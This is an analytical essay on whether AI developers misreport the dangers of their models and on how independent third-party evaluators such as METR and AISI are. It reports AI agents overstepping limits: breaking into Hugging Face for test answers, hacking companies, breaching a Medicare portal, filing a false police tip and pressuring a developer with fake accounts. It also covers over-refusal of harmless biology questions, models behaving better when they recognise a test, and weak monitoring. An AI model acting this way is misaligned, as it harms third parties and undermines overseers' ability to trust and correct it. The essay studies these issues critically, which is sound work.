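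In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the same people had been following a routine of "scare, hype, release" for seven years. In 2019, OpenAI described its GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release, then eventually released it anyway. Some of the people behind that announcement, including Dario Amodei, later founded Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the restricted model, on 9 June. This fits Marcus's pattern, but a company that honestly needed two months to build safeguards would have followed the same timetable.

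Critics and defenders also disagree about how much the restriction cost Anthropic. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argued that a general release would probably have pushed Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that withholding the model was therefore a real sacrifice. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that Wiblin gave no source for this figure and that Anthropic may have been building excitement about an unfinished model before selling shares to the public.

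If Wiblin is right, exaggerating the danger would have been a very expensive way to sell software. But Anthropic gave up much less if it lacked the computing capacity to serve the public, and some indirect evidence suggests that it did lack it. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it would remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. Mythos Preview had cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5, so capacity may have been even tighter in April.

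Critics of Anthropic's messaging charged that its warnings help to sell the product. Amodei, now the company's chief executive, responded in August that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was their failure so far to deliver the benefits they had promised, and that people should focus on this instead of messaging and marketing (quoted in Willison, 2026). His response doesn't address the charge that warnings help sales. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) offers a better defence. Developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so even a sincere warning describes something nobody outside the company can see.

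The warnings may also have harmed Anthropic. In April, Fortune (2026) cited a report that Anthropic had privately told top American officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the new restricted version. It later lifted the controls on Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reported a problem with Fable 5, and Anthropic's warnings may not have influenced the order. Still, a developer that tells officials its models are dangerous should expect some officials to act on the warning, which makes a false alarm riskier for the developer than the marketing theory assumes.

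More than 40 security specialists and executives objected to the suspension in a letter described in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They said that defenders would suffer more than attackers, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could also write a "proof of concept", which demonstrates that a flaw is exploitable. Alex Stamos, who led the effort, said that only the Mythos models could turn these demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Many of the signatories work for companies that use or sell such tools, so they also had an interest in the outcome.

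### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

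For *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find in June. It combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of the ability to exploit known flaws, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

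Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

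Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos Preview and other leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The company was a Glasswing partner and sells security products, so it had reason to be enthusiastic. In curl, a heavily audited free program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. However, curl had already been through several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in this kind of work are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, both of which save defenders time.

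Anthropic's decision to restrict the model fits honest caution, because two outside organisations found a real advance in the skill that most worried it. The sales message is harder to judge. A stronger ability to exploit flaws makes attackers more dangerous, but a bank mainly needs to find and repair flaws in its own software, and the model's advantage over older, cheaper ones is less clear for that work. Experts quoted in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) said that defence doesn't require the most advanced models, which most small and medium-sized businesses can't consistently afford. AISI recommends regular updates, access controls and good logs. Some customers may need basic measures like these but hear mostly about advanced models.

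The sellers have since made the warning more urgent. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies said in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). All four named companies sell security products. If the attacks never come, the extra defences may have prevented them, or the warning may have been exaggerated.

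### Permission for sale

OpenAI's danger ratings and security products also developed together. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking. Fortune notes that this was also the first model OpenAI had directly trained to find software flaws. OpenAI had therefore deliberately built part of the ability it rated as dangerous, though defenders need that ability too.

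OpenAI then introduced different levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a standard version of GPT-5.5, a less restricted one for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialists. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive on security tasks and wasn't meant to be significantly more capable. An ordinary user whose request triggers the filter may see a message suggesting that they apply for trusted access, so the safeguard also advertises a version with fewer safeguards.

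In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced GPT-5.6-Cyber. In the company's own test, the model completed 95% of advanced security requests. The standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%, or 2% with its outer filters removed for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber was more skilful at turning known flaws into attacks on one benchmark, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on finding and reporting flaws.

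This extra willingness may be expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists prices of $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, two and a half times the $5 and $30 that Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* gives for standard GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is an older model, so the difference isn't purely a charge for lifting safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, launched Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 at the same price of $10 and $50.

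In theory, a developer that charges more for a version that refuses less can profit from making its standard filters too strict. Nobody has shown that OpenAI does this. It vets applicants for the less restricted version, and some of what the standard model refuses to provide would plainly help thieves, such as a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection. Outsiders cannot tell whether the filters are stricter than necessary, because they would need to see the refused requests and OpenAI's reasons for refusing them.

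OpenAI's handling of its next model, Astra, is further evidence of honest caution. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest danger level for hacking. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built them into a working attack that took control of the computer. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release and trained it to refuse more harmful requests. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

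OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, said the company was also monitoring the model for unauthorised actions, which required significant computing resources. These measures took time and money, and OpenAI's rating followed the test results. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.6-Cyber went on sale days after the first warning about Astra. OpenAI therefore had a product that could benefit from the alarm, and it had assigned the "Critical" rating itself.

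### Biology safeguards without proof of danger

Developers have less to gain from exaggerating biological danger, because banks and hospitals don't buy protection against biological weapons from them. The credence-goods models predict that a developer will understate this danger, since safeguards against it bring in little revenue to offset their cost.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI says it outlined plans for stronger safeguards the following month, as its own models approached its "High" threshold for biology. Both decisions are consistent with honest caution, though that caution probably cost the companies fairly little money. Anthropic's filters blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological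 weapons, so few paying customers would have noticed them.

By the time Anthropic launched Fable 5, caution had greater downsides. The company was no longer certain that the narrow filter was enough, because models had become better at practical science and well-resourced groups might try to misuse them. In one test, its newest models outperformed AI systems built for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic hadn't trained its models for this task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

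Anthropic responded by sending most biology and chemistry questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at launch because developing a more precise filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The broad filter protected the public and let programmers use the model sooner, but most of the inconvenience fell on biologists. In August, an update cut diverted biology requests by about 85%, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

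Anthropic's later system cards continued to use two thresholds for biological danger, a lower one for known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel kinds. In September 2026, the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that even Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

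The best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 novices worked on biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and about 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

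The 2025 safeguards may therefore have protected against a danger that didn't yet exist, at least among beginners. Anthropic adopted them before the results were available, so this doesn't make them dishonest. The trial also doesn't settle how dangerous newer models are. So few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. Anthropic says that Fable 5 now outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, which would be a large change since mid-2025. A trial with novices also can't show how much AI would help a trained team, which is one of the company's newer concerns. Until someone repeats the experiment with current models and more skilled participants, nobody outside the company can tell whether the 2026 safeguards are excessive.

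### Break-ins that came to light late

The clearest signs of undertreatment come from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test they were taking. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had hacked three other companies some months before, which nobody had noticed at the time. A contractor's mistake had given a test environment access to the internet, and the models stole data from one company and planted malware at another.

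Freedman runs an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI companies, so the article's conclusion suits that organisation. But the facts come from the companies themselves and support the article's main complaint that the public learned of these incidents only because the developers chose to disclose them.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one June case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting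 and reporting it "unacceptable".

These safeguards were too weak, but whether the developers were dishonest is less clear. Anthropic searched old records and published what it found, which it would hardly have done if it only wanted to hide problems. But it apparently didn't look until a rival had admitted a break-in, which made admitting one less embarrassing. Waiting to look resembles testing less to avoid bad news, but an ordinary monitoring failure would look the same. The public also sees only the incidents that companies disclose, so it can't tell how many they keep quiet about.

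Late safety reports fit the credence-goods models better. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a system card and published one in August. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber and promised a system card "at a later date". A developer that publishes its report after the launch gets the revenue immediately and avoids questions that could have delayed the release. A late report doesn't prove that a model was unsafe, and the report may still be accurate.

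Employees have sometimes been more worried than their companies' public reports suggested. In November 2026, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

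These employees were talking about unreleased models, for which the companies had not yet published a final assessment. Their warnings therefore do not yet show a gap between what staff believe and what a company publishes, which would be strong evidence of a self-serving diagnosis. A company that holds back a model its staff distrust is behaving as it should. The more immediate concern is that the companies may already use these models internally, where outsiders have even less information. The evaluator METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. For now, the staff warnings could reflect either undertreatment or honest caution.

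### Harmless questions that went to a weaker model

Excessive safeguards are easier to measure, because anyone with access can ask a harmless question and see whether the safeguards intervene. Anthropic said Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the AI newsletter The Batch, collected higher figures from independent testers, including Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and the team behind the Agents' Last Exam test.

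| Source of the figure | What it covers | Share refused or sent to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary user sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | A mixture of economically useful tasks | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are consistent. Most people rarely ask about viruses or hacking, so a filter that blocks nearly every biology question can still leave most sessions unaffected. The company's average, though reassuring for a typical customer, was almost irrelevant to a biologist.

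Vals AI also scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of the questions. These were exam questions and can't have been very dangerous. The refusals affected most users less than this suggests, because Opus 4.8 usually gave the right answer.

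Anthropic had little to gain from these refusals. They annoyed customers, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, cost the same as Fable 5, so the company earned no premium for removing safeguards. The filters look like honest caution applied too broadly, partly because Anthropic was in a hurry to launch. The company later relaxed them, as either an honest developer or one that cared only about sales would have done. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to intervene than those of Opus 5.

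The safeguards also made it harder for outsiders to check the diagnosis. Testers who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search its logs to find out which model had answered each question. Mythos 5, which had fewer filters, wasn't publicly available, so the testers couldn't use it to measure the underlying model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5. Anthropic had begun keeping all users' questions for 30 days to detect misuse, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its secret test questions.

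## Separate evaluators and second opinions in AI

Someone with only ordinary customer access to an AI model can't test much beyond its filters. Some outside evaluators can learn more because a developer gives them access to a version with fewer safeguards, shows them unpublished results or lets them work in its offices. An evaluator that neither sells safeguards nor pays for them has none of the developer's usual reasons to misreport a danger, but it needs the developer's permission to do most of this work.

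### Who lets the evaluators in

The nonprofit METR measures what AI models can do on their own and reviews developers' claims about risk. It has been checking Anthropic's claims since at least October 2025, the date of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September system card, Anthropic did not pay for the work. The company supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR relied mainly on this information and ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final wording.

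METR has since gained more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would be able to see much of what an employee can see. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that it can make them remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic also chose SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but it chose its evaluators itself.

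Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The UK's AISI tests models with their hacking safeguards switched off and publishes its own reports. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers.

Even the same evaluator can work under very different terms, as three of METR's assessments from 2026 show.

| METR's assessment | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
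|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days with the model, plus information from Anthropic | Could edit the summary |
| Misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| AI's role in Anthropic's research, November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

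None of these arrangements lets METR delay a release. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. METR's reviews can also come too late to influence a release. The October review covered models from mid-July, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. The US government made Anthropic suspend two models in June, using powers that no evaluator has.

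### The same answer for different reasons

METR's October review concerned misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as low. It argued that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It also argued that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, judging by earlier models, the training process and the company's tests. If a model did misbehave, the report argued, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

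Anthropic's report included some unfavorable findings. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

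Suppose two mechanics both tell a driver that a car is safe. The first thinks the brakes are good. The second doubts the brakes but points out that the car can't go faster than 20 miles per hour. The difference starts to matter when somebody fits a bigger engine, and AI developers make their models more capable every few months. If METR is right, Anthropic needs better safeguards before it has much more capable models. Readers would not have learned this from a bare statement that the risk is low.

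METR described the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could find flaws in its argument but not dangers that the company had failed to record. After Anthropic commented, they changed some wording but none of their conclusions. We don't know whether Anthropic would have used its veto on a harsher review.

METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May on Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and crude to be strong evidence in any case. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of such automation, suggested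 that the model wasn't capable enough.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low in July. But METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The two conclusions are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

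In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating but criticised the case for it. In May at least, METR had evidence from outside Anthropic for agreeing. A sceptic might still expect the same pattern from an evaluator that wants to be invited back, so a better test of METR's independence will come when it thinks a risk is high.

### What turned up when outsiders were looking

Preparing for an outside review can expose a problem before the reviewer has read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' tests and found three break-ins at other companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling records for METR noticed a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review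 the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

Outsiders can also explain the same facts differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

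AISI and Anthropic investigated separately. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because they were better at recognising a test. The first explanation would mean that the training is working as a safeguard, while the second would make good behaviour in the test little evidence of how the models would act elsewhere.

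A developer has a reason to prefer the more flattering explanation of its own incidents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a complaint that Anthropic had told Congress its earlier incidents were best explained by a configuration mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled the matter better.

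Outside testers also make mistakes. AISI deliberately left Mythos 5 connected to the internet, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. The misconfigured tests behind all four break-ins in Anthropic's records came from a single outside partner.

### 154 findings without a documented response

A second diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies act on outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, and the researchers classed 211 of these as evidence of a possible safety hazard under developers' own safety policies.

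They then looked at 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

A company's action counted as a response only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or restricted access, and said publicly that the finding had prompted it. Companies may have fixed some problems without announcing it, or already been working on them. They may also have good reason not to disclose a fix, since explaining how they repaired a filter could help people get around it. The 86% therefore probably overstates how often companies did nothing, though outsiders cannot tell an undisclosed fix from neglect.

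METR's reviews had some effect that this count would leave out, but the effect was on reports, and correcting a report doesn't make a model safer. In March, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to publish a revised version of a report on sabotage risk after the review, and in May it expected Anthropic to do the same for the report with the miscounted survey.

The Belfer researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. The researchers recommend formal procedures for response and follow-up, like those used in food, drugs, transport and other industries. Even just requiring a company to answer each serious finding in writing would show whether it had fixed the problem, disagreed with the evaluator or ignored the report.

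### Rules for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard for individual evaluations called AEF-1. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026), evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, have enough time and computing power for a thorough evaluation, and control its scope, its methods and the presentation of its results. Passages quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also bar the developer from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances and require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

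More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. It sets out stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside a company:

- AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds.
- Each developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
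- Evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may remove material only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including funding that continues if their conclusions are unflattering.
- They should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

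The exception for intellectual property could be large. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But readers who didn't want to take Anthropic's word for its conclusions have to trust METR instead, because they can't check the removed evidence themselves.

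The rule on payment prevents a developer from buying a good result, but it would also rule out Bester and Dahm's scheme, in which the inspector's pay depends partly on the diagnosis so that a careless inspector loses money. A bonus for accuracy, like the one in Gujarat, might still be acceptable.

The January proposal for frontier AI auditing covers whole companies as well as individual models. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose limits on the other services an auditor may sell, though evidence from accounting suggests that such limits may increase confidence in audits more than they improve audit quality.

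Many of the people behind these rules work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR. They know what an evaluator needs, but they would also gain from more demand for evaluations and from rules that their own organisations can easily meet.

### Job offers, donors and the next invitation

Bak-Coleman considers AEF-1 full of loopholes. Its checklist covers evaluation staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not people who have just left or are about to join. One evaluator on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about current employment. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

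METR disclosed the job talks itself, but disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to please a future employer. The easy solution is to take people off an assessment once they start discussing a job with the company being assessed.

Former employees are a harder case. In September, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* and warned that AI companies were on track to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society. Someone with those views seems unlikely to be lenient with Anthropic, and a former member of its safety team knows where to look for problems. A long ban on hiring such people would therefore make evaluators more independent but less competent.

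Evaluators' friendships are harder to regulate than their employment. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) also objects to the evaluators' funding, saying that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators. AEF-1 doesn't require these donors to disclose their stakes. A donor with shares in Anthropic would profit from a reassuring report, but people often donate to AI safety groups because they are worried about AI, and they might prefer an alarming one. It isn't clear which way this would bias an evaluator, if at all. Publishing donors' stakes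 would take little effort and let readers judge for themselves.

The objection about future access is the hardest to answer. AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so it can't stop an evaluator from worrying about the next one. Adan and colleagues similarly argue that researchers who depend on industry resources may avoid findings that could put their access at risk, even if nobody censors them. Working inside the company could make this worse, because the evaluator has more to lose. A ban on retaliation would help only in obvious cases, since a company can always find another reason not to renew an agreement.

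Some people involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first critique, published in late November, by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman replied with a second critique on 3 December. METR's internal policy is broader than the AEF-1 checklist. Staff must ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. That test could cover job talks, friendships and donors, but METR applies it to itself.

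### Testers with something to sell

METR has no filter or monitoring system to sell after a worrying result. Commercial testers may sell such products or hope to win other work from the same client.

Suppose a firm tests a developer's model, and reporting a severe danger would earn it an average of 15 from selling extra filters. The same report would cost it an average of 10 in future testing work, because developers prefer testers who don't cause delays. The firm therefore gains an average of 5 by exaggerating. If a new rule stops it from selling filters, a severe report costs it 10, so the firm has a reason to understate the danger. These figures are hypothetical, but the example suggests that a ban on side sales works properly only if the developer doesn't decide who gets the next testing contract.

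The September letter would prevent an evaluator from doing other significant business with AI developers. Under that rule, Accenture could evaluate Anthropic only if it had no such business with the company. But the rule doesn't directly cover sales to anyone else. A security firm could test OpenAI's models for free, publish an alarming report and then sell protection to banks that use those models. An evaluator profits most from exaggerating the risk in this case, yet only the letter's general requirement to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest would apply.

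An evaluator's investors can have their own interests. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, and Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has a stake, it part-owns a company assessing its main rival, though there is no public evidence that it controls Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't bar it from the job. American guidelines for heart doctors offer a compromise by letting panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss the relevant recommendations but not vote on them.

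Developers can also buy companies that test AI systems. OpenAI has reportedly acquired Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses. Owning such a company may help a developer find problems earlier, but the company can't provide an outside check on its owner. The signatories of the September letter would not accept Promptfoo as an embedded evaluator at any AI company. Businesses that use its software to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's would also be relying on a test supplied by OpenAI.

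### What outsiders don't know

The heart study suggested that doctors who also treat patients can be better at some parts of the diagnosis. An AI evaluator who doesn't know how a developer trained its model is at a similar disadvantage.

In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this conclusion relied partly on information from Anthropic. Tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, so an outsider needs more than access to the model to show that it can't do something dangerous.

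Alignment is even harder to judge from outside. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk that humans lose control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies don't make standard claims that anyone could check. A model may do well on an alignment test because it is well behaved or because it learned in training to pass such tests. Evaluators are unlikely to be able to tell which without seeing the training records.

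Much of the developer's knowledge is transferable, because an evaluator can read those records without having built the safeguards. The developer can also keep running its own tests and use them to design better filters. Separation in AI can therefore mean adding a second diagnosis for the public rather than taking diagnosis away from the developer. This would duplicate some of the work but preserve the economies of scope.

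Even full access would leave some questions unanswered. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They consider the top two levels impossible for now, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest.

### Several evaluators with the same blind spot

AI evaluators who use the same methods may make some of the same errors. Suppose each evaluator misses one severe danger in ten, and half of these misses come from a weakness in methods they all use. Two evaluators will then both miss about 5.3% of severe dangers, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Adding more evaluators can't bring the figure below 5%.

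If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, every evaluator who uses similar tests may get the same reassuring result. Anthropic's Risk Report acknowledges that this ability may be more common than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, an unusual second opinion because the assessment concerned Claude models.

A report by several institutes is not necessarily based on several separate tests. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by a ten-member international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud and translated test data, but there is no record that it ran a model. Its work may have improved the tests, but it couldn't have caught a mistake in how the leading institutes ran the models.

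METR, AISI and the developers sometimes reach different conclusions, as they did on Anthropic's safeguards and on the newer models' good behaviour. This is some evidence that their judgements are at least partly independent. They may still make some of the same errors, particularly when METR works mainly from Anthropic's data. A second evaluator is more useful if it starts with different evidence, for example by examining training records while the first runs behavioural tests.

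### Keeping up with the releases

Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026. An evaluator checking each one has about ten weeks per model, and other companies' models also need testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that one evaluator can cover several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. But the assessment covered a single month, and METR published the report two months later.

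Repeating an existing test is probably cheap compared with training a frontier model, but skilled evaluators are scarce, and so are tests that the latest models can't easily pass. After testing Mythos 5, METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to find the model's limits, so each advance in AI makes the next evaluation more expensive. A developer's records can also be too numerous for evaluators to read. Six people couldn't read the 9.2 million records that Anthropic flagged, and if they use Claude to search them, they are relying on the system they are evaluating.

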